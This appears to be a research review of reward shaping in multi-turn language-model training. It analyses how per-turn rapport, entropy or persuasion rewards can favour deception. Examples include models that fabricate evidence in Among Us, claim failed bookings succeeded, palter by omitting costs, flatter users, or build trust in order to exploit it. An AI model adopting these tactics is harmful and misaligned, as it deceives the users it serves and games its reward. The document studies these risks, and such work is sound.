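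A shaping reward that preserves the best policy cannot permanently fix a faulty base reward. If "role-playing video" is the best policy under the base reward, it is also the best policy with correct shaping, and a teacher that trained long enough would settle on it. The better adaptation could therefore mean that training stopped before the teacher learned to exploit the flaw, or that the leftover reward for the final belief made a different policy optimal. Alternatively, the baseline may have been stuck with a style that earned a lot of reward but not the most, and the per-turn rewards may have helped the teacher find one that earned more and adapted better.

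Win rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they measure how the trained teachers behave, not which policy is optimal for the reward. A direct test would be to train two teachers, differing only in whether the final potential is set to zero, until neither improves. If setting it to zero removed the gain in adaptation, the leftover term must have caused the gain. If the gain remained and the base reward was at least as high as the baseline's, faster or more reliable learning would be the better explanation. Comparing the difference reward with the plain accuracy reward can't replace this test, because neither meets the theorem's conditions.

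In the exercise task, the base reward checks whether the recommendation is correct. The adviser gets the recommendation right by identifying the user, so the leftover term probably favours much the same policy as the base reward. The rise from 68.5% to 87.5% therefore fits the idea that shaping helped the adviser learn a policy it would otherwise have missed. But the rise may also reflect better generalisation to new users. Wan and colleagues found that the baseline did much worse on new users than on those it had trained with, and suggest that it had memorised links between superficial details and particular strategies. The per-turn reward taught the adviser to ask questions that distinguish between users, which also works with new users. The theorem doesn't cover this effect, because it only compares policies on the task used for training.

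If the base reward ignores something the developer wants, such as adapting to the student, adding a reward for the final belief may help, even though it changes the best policy. But that reward then becomes part of the task's definition, and the developer has to justify its weight as they would for any other objective.

### Controlling behaviour

The entropy rewards had a worse effect. Teachers trained on them did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one case, a student had said she preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to the teacher trying to convince the classifier that the student was a particular type, instead of adapting to her real one. They describe it as a problem with entropy-based rewards generally, but the conversation they use to contrast entropy with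 accuracy comes from a teacher trained on plain entropy.

This happens because entropy measures how certain the classifier is, not whether it is right. Suppose the student prefers stories, the classifier starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type, and γ = 1. The classifier ends at 0.95 for stories if the teacher asks the student what she likes, and at 0.95 for hands-on activities if the teacher steers the whole lesson towards them. The total rewards, after multiplying by 9, are as follows.

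| Teacher's approach | Accuracy difference | Log-accuracy difference | Entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, and the classifier ends at 0.95 for stories | 4.05 | 5.78 | 4.45 |
| Steers, and the classifier ends at 0.95 for hands-on | −4.05 | −20.72 | 4.45 |

The entropy difference is the same in both cases. A teacher can steer every student towards hands-on activities and get the full per-turn reward without finding out what the student wants. So rewarding the change in entropy instead of its level does not, by itself, remove the incentive to steer. It does limit how often the teacher can get the reward, since a reward based on the entropy level would reward the same false certainty at every turn.

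Wan and colleagues recommend removing this incentive by comparing the belief with the student's true type, as the accuracy rewards do. Setting the end potential to zero also removes it, because the choice between asking and steering then depends only on the base reward. An entropy potential could still slow learning, because some of the replies that raise it would mislead the classifier.

Using the true type works less well when the teacher is unsure of it and can't easily ask. The following calculation is based on the formulas and doesn't appear in the paper. Suppose the student's earlier messages suggest a 60% probability of stories, and the classifier would give the same estimate if the teacher carried on normally. The classifier's average final probability for the true type is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the teacher instead acts as though the student had clearly chosen stories,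 the classifier moves to 0.95 for stories, and the average rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. With the weight of 9, pretending to know adds about 0.63 to the average return. Under the log-accuracy difference, pretending lowers the average return by about 5, because the logarithm gives confident errors a large penalty. Average log-accuracy is highest when the classifier's belief matches the real probabilities, so a teacher gains nothing by making the classifier overconfident. This could be one reason why the log-accuracy difference produced the best conversations, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

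Asking the student is better than pretending under both accuracy rewards, as long as she can answer. But the trainer needs to know her true type to compute either reward. A simulation specifies the true type in its set-up. A developer training on conversations with real customers would have to ask them afterwards or infer their type from the same conversations. If the label comes from a classifier that the model can influence, the reward again depends more on certainty than on accuracy.

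The simulated students had fixed preferences, so steering could only mislead the classifier. A real student, however, might come to believe that she learns best through hands-on activities because her teacher keeps telling her so. If the trainer then used her answer as the true label, it would match the classifier's prediction, and even a reward for accuracy would favour the steering.

### Rewarding a speaker for changing what listeners believe

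Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for changing the beliefs of the participants it was talking to, whereas the tutoring task used the belief of a classifier outside the conversation. Their models played a version of *Among Us*, a game in which one player is secretly an imposter. The other players, called crewmates, try to finish tasks around a small grid of rooms while the imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate finds a body, the players each get two turns to discuss who did it, and then they vote to eject someone. The crewmates win by ejecting the imposter or completing the tasks.

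Before the discussion and after each message, the trainer asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. B is the sum of the probabilities that they give to the true imposter. A crewmate who has just spoken receives

B(after the message) − B(before the message)

with a weight, on top of the rewards for winning and for completing tasks. The imposter receives the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it learns to lower the crewmates' belief in the truth.

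This reward is a difference in a score, but the differences don't cancel as the theorem requires, because each player receives only the changes that follow its own messages. Suppose a crewmate's accusation raises B from 1.0 to 1.6, the imposter's denial lowers it to 1.0, and the crewmate's second message raises it to 1.6 again. The crewmate has received 1.2 before weighting, though B has risen by only 0.6. Setting B to zero at the end of the discussion wouldn't fix this unless each player also received the changes caused by others. The formula also has no γ, although training discounts the rewards.

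Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model, RWKV with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it mainly with four crewmates and one imposter. The untrained model won fewer than 20% of games as the crewmates. The fully trained model won about twice as often as one trained only on the game's own rewards. Most of that gain came from training the crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. Crewmates trained without the speaking reward still shared their suspicions in coherent messages. Against imposters that had also been trained, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

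The trained crewmates accused players by name and gave evidence, for example that someone had been leaving the room where the body was. But they often made up the evidence, choosing whatever would persuade the others to vote out the imposter. The reward depends on the imposter's true identity, just as the accuracy rewards depend on the student's true type. It does not depend on whether the message is true, so a false report that leads listeners to the right answer gets the same reward as a true one with the same effect.

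Even accusing someone at random may earn a positive reward on average. In an invented example, each crewmate starts by suspecting the four other players equally, at 0.25 each. The speaker then claims to have seen one of them near the body, and every listener except the accused raises its suspicion of that player to 0.6, dividing the remaining 0.4 equally among the other three. If the accused is the imposter, three listeners each raise their belief in the true imposter by 0.35, and B rises by 1.05. If not, the accused knows the claim is false and doesn't change its mind, while the other two listeners each lower their belief in the true imposter by about 0.12, so B falls by about 0.23. The speaker has a one in four chance of being right, so the average reward is about 0.09 before weighting. Listeners who learn from their mistakes should come to ignore such claims, but Sarkar and colleagues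 kept one crewmate fixed during training to stop the crewmates from agreeing on arbitrary signals, and that crewmate can't learn to be more sceptical.

The experiment does not show that the speaking reward caused the invented evidence. The fully trained model also learned to predict its next observation in the game, which helped it imitate the style of observations in its messages. It also received the ordinary reward for winning, which favours persuasion too. Isolating the speaking reward's effect would require counting false statements with and without that reward. Sarkar and colleagues regard the behaviour as potentially dangerous outside the game and propose optimising for truthfulness in future work.

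## Can a reward for rapport pay for exploiting the user later?

A reward for rapport can make later exploitation worthwhile if the model keeps that reward after exploiting the user's trust. In the savings example, the honest and exploitative conversations share an opening, so a per-turn judge has to score that opening the same in both. Even a judge that knew the customer's private thoughts could at most estimate how often the current policy goes on to exploit customers like her, and lower the score for every such opening.

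The trainer therefore has to deal with the problem at the later turn, by deducting what the model earned for rapport. Potential-based shaping does this when the end potential is zero. Other per-turn rewards may not, and they can then favour deceptive set-up in four ways:

- The scorer gives a misleading reply a higher score than an honest one.
- The bonus covers the cost of building the trust that exploitation needs.
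- Retrospective attribution credits the set-up because the exploitation worked.
- Rapport has a large weight early and a small one late, so losing it costs little.

### When the misleading reply scores higher

Suppose the customer asks whether she could take her money out of the bond early. The assistant can reply "Yes, at a charge of 10% of the balance" or just "Yes." Both replies are true, but the second misleads her by omitting the charge. A judge that scores her trust after each reply will probably give the second a higher score, because the charge is unwelcome news. A judge that had the bond's terms could catch a false claim, but here it would have to look for an omission.

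Suppose the base reward is 1.0 for serving her honestly and 0.9 for exploiting her, and the misleading reply earns an extra reward m of 0.15. Misleading her and then exploiting her earns 1.05, which is more than the 1.0 for honesty throughout. The assistant could also mislead her and then mention the charge before she buys. If this correction doesn't lower the base reward, the policy earns 1.15, the most of the three. If it lowers the base reward by 0.2, because she now doubts the rest of the advice, the policy earns only 0.95, and misleading and then exploiting her earns the most.

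This is also why exploitation could earn a higher return in the earlier trust example despite its lower base reward, because the set-up replies raised trust faster than the candid ones. Setting the end potential to zero removes m from the return. Under single-turn optimisation m stays, and the model can learn the misleading reply without planning, since that reply earns a higher reward on its own turn.

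### When the bonus pays for building trust

Now suppose the judge has no such bias, so the assistant earns the same bonus for building trust whatever it does afterwards. Four numbers are enough to work out when the bonus makes exploitation the best policy:

- h is the base reward for serving the user honestly.
- g is the base reward for exploiting a user who trusts the assistant.
- c is the cost of building that trust, such as a small penalty for each extra turn.
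- b is the total bonus for building it.

Assume that the assistant can't exploit a user who doesn't trust it, and that trust doesn't change the reward for honest service. Serving the user honestly right away earns h. Building trust first and then serving her honestly earns h − c + b, while building trust and then exploiting her earns g − c + b.

Exploitation has to beat both alternatives. Once the assistant has built trust, −c + b is the same for either ending, so g must be greater than h. To beat honest service at once, g − c + b must also be greater than h. Exploitation is therefore the best policy only if

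g > h and b > h + c − g

The table uses h = 1.0 and c = 0.4.

| Policy | g = 1.2, b = 0 | g = 1.2, b = 0.3 | g = 0.9, b = 0.3 | g = 0.9, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve honestly at once | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Build trust, then serve honestly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Build trust, then exploit | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With g = 1.2 and no bonus, the best policy is to serve the user honestly at once. Exploitation becomes best once the bonus exceeds 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.2, so a bonus of 0.3 is enough. With g = 0.9, no bonus makes exploitation best, because an assistant that has already built trust still earns 0.1 more by being honest. A bonus above 0.4 only makes the assistant build trust it doesn't need before serving the user honestly.

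A bonus can therefore replace an honest best policy with an exploitative one only if g lies between h and h + c, here between 1.0 and 1.4. Above that range, exploitation is best even without a bonus. The range narrows as trust becomes easier to build, and it disappears if good service alone builds trust.

Within this range, the base reward is already faulty because it is higher for exploiting a trusting user than for serving her. A bank could introduce this fault by rewarding sales as well as suitability. Without the rapport bonus, the fault does no harm, because building the trust loses more reward than exploiting it gains. The bonus makes up the difference, so building trust in order to exploit it increases the total reward.

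Trust may also improve honest service, for example by making the customer more willing to explain what she needs. If it raises the base reward for honest service from 1.0 to 1.3, no rapport bonus can make exploitation, at 1.2, the higher-reward choice. So a rapport bonus is safest where trust raises the reward for honest service more than the reward for exploitation.

The result also changes if the later turn deducts the bonus. With a zero end potential, the assistant loses the 0.3 it gained whichever ending it chooses, and the totals return to those in the first column. If the shaping uses plain differences and keeps the end potential, exploitation remains the best policy if the user notices less than a third of the time, assuming that her trust returns to its starting level when she does.

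### When hindsight credits the set-up

A trainer who waits until the conversation is over can see whether the assistant later exploited the trust it had built. This helps only if exploitation lowers the final score.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, apply retrospective attribution to simulated social situations. In SOTOPIA, the environment they use, language models play two characters, each with a private goal, such as persuading a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads the finished conversation and scores how far a character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. It then rates how much each of the character's replies contributed. The reward for reply t is

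r_t = G × A_t

where G is the outcome and A_t is the attribution, a number between 0 and 1.

Under the attribution instructions, the judge should consider how critical a reply was to the result, "not the quality of the utterance itself", and effective replies are defined as those that lead to a positive response. A misleading claim that closes a deal would therefore get a high attribution, and an honest warning that makes the other character hesitate would get a low one. Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim in a negotiation may help to secure a better outcome, as an example of how loosely the quality of single replies is related to success.

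Suppose the bank gives its assistant the goal of selling the bond. In the exploitative conversation, the outcome scores 9 and the judge gives the remark about inflation an attribution of 1, so the remark's reward is 9. In the honest conversation, the outcome scores 3 and the attribution is a third, so the same remark's reward is 1. Scoring the outcome by the customer's interests would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a set-up reply with full attribution in a conversation that scores 6 would still get a reward of 6, while a candid reply with half attribution in a conversation that scores 10 would get 5.

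Yu and colleagues use these labels to fit a reward model, which predicts the label of each reply from the transcript up to that point. Both conversations have the same transcript when the assistant mentions inflation, so if they are equally common, the reward model learns to predict the average label for that remark, which is 5. They then train the policy on the predicted rewards by single-turn optimisation. The policy generates 16 alternative replies to the same transcript, and GRPO makes those with the highest predicted rewards more likely.

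The remark about inflation therefore keeps its reward whatever the trained assistant does next, and a sales pitch that leaves out the charge can earn a high reward at its own turn. Training could thus combine separately rewarded replies into a deceptive set-up. But single-turn training also makes it harder for the assistant to discover a new set-up. The labels come from conversations that GPT-4o held with itself in 100 scenarios, and if GPT-4o seldom exploited trust in those conversations, the reward model has few examples of successful exploitation to learn from.

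The attributions in SOTOPIA-RL don't have to add up to 1, so the rewards in a conversation don't have to add up to its outcome. Yu and colleagues also tested a version in which the attributions do add up to 1. On 14 difficult scenarios, training with that version gave a goal score of 6.74, compared with 7.21 for the unrestricted attributions. Because they trained the model on single turns, the guarantee of potential-based shaping didn't apply even to the version whose rewards add up to the outcome.

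Their full method also rewards the relationship between the characters and the knowledge a character gains, using the same attribution as for the goal. It rescales each of the three rewards to between 0 and 1, then averages them. The printed formula doesn't make clear whether the rescaling uses one conversation or many. If it uses one, G cancels out because it multiplies every reply's reward equally, so the pivotal reply in a failed conversation earns as much as the pivotal reply in a successful one.

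Yu and colleagues argue that rewarding progress towards the goal at every turn would neglect replies that help only indirectly, by building rapport or keeping the other character engaged. Their results give this argument some support. On the difficult scenarios, the model's goal score was 6.76 before reinforcement learning. Training on the relationship reward alone raised it to 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from the goal reward alone, and combining all three rewards raised it to 7.81. The combined reward also raised the relationship score from 2.49 to 3.41 on a scale from −5 to 5, while the goal reward alone left it unchanged.

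In the blanket scenario, the trained character acknowledges that the blanket is comfortable, offers to stay close to the fire, and then suggests sharing. None of this is deceptive, and a developer would understandably want to reward it.

The advantage of the combined reward is less clear when people do the scoring. Human raters gave the model trained on the combined reward 5.89 for goal completion and the model trained on the goal reward alone 5.80, a much smaller gap than in GPT-4o's scores. They rated only 28 conversations for each model, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

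The gains depended on hindsight. When GPT-4o labelled each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below its starting score. At least with this method, a trainer who gives up hindsight to avoid crediting deception would lose the gains as well.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, report a similar problem when models are trained on whole conversations with a single reward at the end, without explicitly attributing that reward to individual replies. A poor reply in the middle can receive a lot of credit if the conversation ends well. They therefore used a second judge to check whether each reply was natural, reasoned and properly formatted, and a reply that failed could not gain from the final reward. A fluent, well-reasoned lie could pass all these checks and still be rewarded.

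Yu and colleagues did not measure deception. Their safety tests covered toxic text and questions about everyday morality, and they acknowledge that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour in deployed agents. The closest measure in their main results, a score from −10 to 0 for breaking moral rules or laws, was −0.06 both before and after training on the difficult scenarios. The score for material gain, on a scale from −5 to 5, rose from 0.56 to 1.16. Better bargaining would raise both the material and relationship scores, but so would deception that the other character did not notice.

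### When rapport counts early and hardly counts late

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains on whole conversations because single-turn training overlooks how early replies affect later outcomes. It uses SOTOPIA and similar environments, and rewards each reply for six qualities: progress towards the goal, strategy, care for the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence and general quality. For each quality, a reward model writes two to four pass-or-fail criteria suited to that moment in the conversation. The score s is the share of criteria the reply passes.

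The process reward for a turn is

0.3 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆)

where the weights w add up to 1. The last turn also earns the outcome score with a weight of 1, and γ is 0.95.

The weights emphasise coherence, character and rapport in early turns, and goals and strategy in middle turns. In late turns, they balance a good ending against preserving the relationship. The reward model classifies the stage of the conversation and proposes the weights, each of which is capped at 0.5.

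The model can earn the process reward at every turn, so process rewards with a weight of 0.3 can add more to the return than an outcome reward with a weight of 1. In a twelve-turn conversation with full marks throughout, the process rewards add about 2.76, while success at the end adds 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57. The total process reward depends on the replies and on how long the conversation lasts, so this design does not keep the guarantee.

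Changing the weights creates a further problem if the model can earn most of its reward for rapport early and exploit the user late. SocialRL's own weights vary from turn to turn, but the effect is easier to calculate for a fixed schedule that Wang and colleagues also tested, in which care for the relationship has a weight of 0.30 early, 0.20 in the middle and 0.10 late. An early reply with full marks for the relationship gains 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09, while a late reply with no marks for the relationship loses only 0.03.

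Suppose a model has built rapport and could spend the last four of twelve turns on a misleading sales pitch that gets no marks for the relationship. If the other scores stay the same, the pitch increases the return if it raises the chance of a successful outcome by more than about 13 percentage points. With equal weights for all six qualities, the threshold would be about 22 points. A warm pitch that hides the charge might lose no marks at all, in which case any increase in the chance of success would be enough.

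Even if the trainer rewarded changes in rapport instead of its level, changing weights could still let the model gain reward by building rapport and then losing it. A rise of 0.5 with a weight of 0.30 adds 0.15 to the weighted score, while an equal fall with a weight of 0.10 subtracts only 0.05, leaving a net gain of 0.10. To prevent this, the trainer has to deduct rapport at the same weight used to add it, as in Devlin and Kudenko's rule for potentials that change during training.

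Wang and colleagues have good reasons for rewarding relationships. They want models to pursue their goals without damaging the trust cooperation depends on, and they base the schedule on research into how group discussions and personal relationships develop. On a benchmark of simulated social situations, their training raised the goal success of Qwen2.5-7B from 42.3% to 52.3%, averaged over four conversation partners. The other character's opinion of the model also improved more during the conversation, by 0.358 instead of 0.311 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their own implementation of SOTOPIA-RL reached 48.6% and 0.260 on the same two measures.

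They also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed, using GPT-5.5 as the partner.

| Reward used in training | Goal success | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without care for the relationship | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without progress towards the goal | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Equal weights at every turn | 58.7% | 0.472 |
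| Fixed schedule, rapport mostly early | 60.4% | 0.487 |

Removing the score for the relationship reduced goal success by only 1.5 points, but the relationship improved much less. So this score mostly did what Wang and colleagues intended, and the gains in goal success came mainly from the other scores. The weights set by the reward model worked better than equal weights or the fixed schedule, so a developer who gave them up for safety would probably lose some performance.

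In one of their examples, a character called Ethan has to get his friend Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. The untrained model was friendly but left Benjamin to propose a time limit. When Benjamin mentioned a timer, the trained model suggested using one for his next turn, and they agreed on ninety seconds. Benjamin's opinion of Ethan improved by 0.6 in both conversations. Here rapport made an open request easier to accept, and Benjamin later asked for reminders if he slowed down again.

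Wang and colleagues did not measure deception either, and their two main measures could count a successful deception as a good result. The goal judge records a success only if there is a passage in which the other character agrees or makes a commitment. The relationship judge scores only how that character's opinion has changed by the end. If a customer bought the unsuitable bond and thanked the assistant, both scores would be high. The two judges agreed closely with human raters (correlations of 0.930 and 0.946), but the raters were scoring the same two things.

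### When the base reward already favours exploitation

Potential-based shaping with a zero end potential removes the incentives described above if training uses the full return. But it preserves any preference in the base reward, including a preference for exploitation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Lang and colleagues about evaluators who see only part of what happened. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator overrates it, relative to the best policy, by at least the difference in their true values. If the true value of exploitation is 0.6 and that of honesty is 1.0, the evaluator has to overrate exploitation by at least 0.4 more than honesty. A satisfaction survey at the end of the savings conversation could produce an error that large, because the customer won't learn about the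 charge for another two years.

One model that Jiang and colleagues trained suggested eating fried chicken tonight and promised to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The promise can raise the reward at the end of the conversation, but breaking it can't lower that reward, because the simulation ends before the next day. They also trained models on Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide their identities, and rewarded winning. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Surviving werewolves had concealed their identity effectively in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for eliminated ones. The training didn't need a bonus for rapport to reward deception, since deception is part of winning the game.

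Shaping may also help a model discover exploitation sooner. Suppose g is 1.5 in the earlier calculation, so that building trust and exploiting it earns 1.1 without a bonus. A learner that builds trust and then serves the user honestly earns only 0.6, so it may go back to serving users honestly without building trust first, before it ever tries exploitation. For a learner with a table of values, a potential that rises with trust has the same effect as higher initial estimates for the states in which the user trusts it. The learner then tends to return to those states more often, which gives it more chances to discover that exploitation earns more.

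## Has deception of this kind been seen in trained models?

Researchers have trained models that lie, omit bad news and target gullible users because doing so gets better ratings. Nobody seems to have shown a model learning, from a per-turn reward, to build trust in one turn and exploit it in a later one. Most studies that train models use very short conversations, while those that follow deception over many turns test existing models without training them further.

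A definition that doesn't depend on intent makes these studies easier to compare. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits the sender. It calls deception sustained when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth to the sender's benefit. A misleading impression created early in a conversation fits this description. Sympathy that only raises trust doesn't fit until a later turn uses that trust, so a study that looks for false beliefs can miss the early turns of a deceptive set-up.

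### Models trained on thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, the KTO algorithm made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The updated model then talked to new users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

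In one test, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another test, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. This comes closest to a deceptive set-up, because the model is rewarded for its first reply through later ratings. But the harm comes before the reward, and the model doesn't build trust first. Williams and colleagues also call the test's feedback unrealistic.

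Their best-known result comes from conversations with a single reply, in which users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Most users rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% approved of encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged only them. In a longer conversation, a model might draw out such cues with friendly questions. For example, the savings customer mentions that an adviser once sold her something unsuitable. One-reply conversations are too short to show whether a model would learn to do this.

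The ratings were the only reward in these tests, so the fault was in the base reward, and correct shaping would have preserved that fault. The study shows that a simple algorithm can quickly learn to exploit users when the reward already favours doing so. It doesn't show whether a per-turn bonus can make a model exploit users when the base reward alone would not.

Williams and colleagues also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. The result gives little reason to think that training on longer conversations is safe.

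Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice. Adding safety data helped little, even when it was three-quarters of the training set. The harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. All the users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues cite a user study by Wen et al. from the same year that found models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead the people who rate their answers.

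*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on somewhat longer conversations, in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. Each reply in a conversation received equal credit, as in GRPO. The model still learned to exploit the reward model, using some of the same habits that appeared in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a list of options. These habits earn reward in any turn, so the model did not need to set them up in an earlier one. Training on whole conversations makes a deceptive set-up possible, but a model may never learn one if it can raise its score in simpler ways.

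### True statements that mislead

In the savings example, the assistant misleads the customer without saying anything false, which is usually called paltering. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied both paltering and plain false claims in models trained to please users.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop in which the user could see only each product's price and asked the assistant about a feature. The researchers varied only whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or did not know. They tested Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

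| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant's claims depended much less on what it knew, with the strength of the association falling from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liang and colleagues also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability of each answer to estimate its belief. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed, rather than confused it about the facts.

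The claims in the table can be checked against a product list, but paltering is harder to count. Liang and colleagues used another language model to judge it, and report that the training made paltering both more frequent and more harmful. The judge's labels matched the majority of human raters in 70 to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed. But the raters seldom agreed that strongly. Their overall agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. The evidence that this training increases false claims is therefore stronger than the evidence about paltering.

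The experiment supports one part of the argument about deceptive set-up, namely that a model can learn to give a misleading reply without planning ahead if that reply gets a higher reward on that turn. It doesn't show what happens when the same user relies on the answer several turns later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed assistant has also behaved badly after its developer added a reward for individual replies. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

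According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Users rate single replies, so this was a per-turn reward, and it fails the test on totals. OpenAI describes training as giving the model a prompt, rating its responses, and making the higher-rated ones more likely. If each reply was trained only on its own ratings, a user's later regret could not lower the reward for a reply she had liked at the time.

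This is far from proof that a per-turn reward causes deception. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations, and its early assessment was that each may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison in which only the ratings differed. It described excessive agreement in individual replies and reported no later turn in which the model exploited the user's goodwill.

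The case is more informative about detection. OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the model. Users who have been successfully misled would probably also give good ratings, so a trial that relies on satisfaction could also miss a deceptive set-up.

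In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But the bond customer stays satisfied for two years, so her satisfaction would have to be measured for longer than that to count against the reply that misled her.

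### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

*Deception in Dialogue*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, measures deception by its effect on the listener. The researchers tested eight models on four tasks: a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist urges a patient to live more healthily, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over a set of items.

Their measure, belief misalignment, starts from a list of facts that matter to the listener. A language model reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. The listener's error is the sum of the distances between these beliefs and the truth, and

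belief misalignment = (error after the last utterance − error before the first) / number of the speaker's utterances

Take three statements about the bank's bond: it pays 5%, it lasts five years, and withdrawing early is free. The first two are true and the third is false. Suppose the customer starts at 50% for each, so her error is 1.5. After three exploitative replies, she gives each statement 90%. Her error is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the misalignment is (1.1 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.13. After three candid replies, her error is 0.3 and the misalignment is −0.4. The measure ranks the candid conversation as more honest, but it also counts the exploitative one as an improvement, because what she learned about the interest and the term outweighs the one false belief that will cost her money. The choice of facts therefore matters a great deal. (The example is invented, and the researchers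 rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1, so the scores below are best used for comparisons.)

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.584 to 0.738 for four other measures. With so few conversations, its lead over the second-best measure could be due to chance. But both measures based on the listener's beliefs had higher correlations than a count of false statements, which had a correlation of 0.609 and would miss the omitted charge.

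The models deceived in about 26% of turns without any instruction to do so. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had mixed effects. These are the misalignment scores for two sizes of Llama 3.1:

| Task | 8B, before tuning | 8B, after tuning | 70B, before tuning | 70B, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
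| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bargaining | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Only the house seller became more deceptive, and the increase was much larger for the bigger model. A seller can gain by hiding a house's faults, whereas a nutritionist usually has true arguments to use. The researchers suggest that the untuned model may have been unable to engage with the strategic side of selling. Instruction tuning changes a model in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular reward caused the increase.

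The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house-viewing task, scoring each conversation once, at its end. They rewarded some versions for success as a seller, penalized some for the buyer's misalignment, and did both with others. PPO, in the last row, is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
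| Instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, for task reward and against deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| PPO, against deception only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6%, from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned model to 0.11. The researchers say this did not significantly reduce task performance, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained only for task reward also scored 0.40. Supervised training on filtered conversations nearly halved misalignment and kept task reward at 0.52.

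The model trained only to sell had a misalignment of 0.44, compared with 0.42 for the model it started from. This is weak evidence that rewarding the task makes a model deceptive. The difference is small, and the training lowered the task reward it was meant to raise, so the result can't show whether learning to sell better would have involved more deception.

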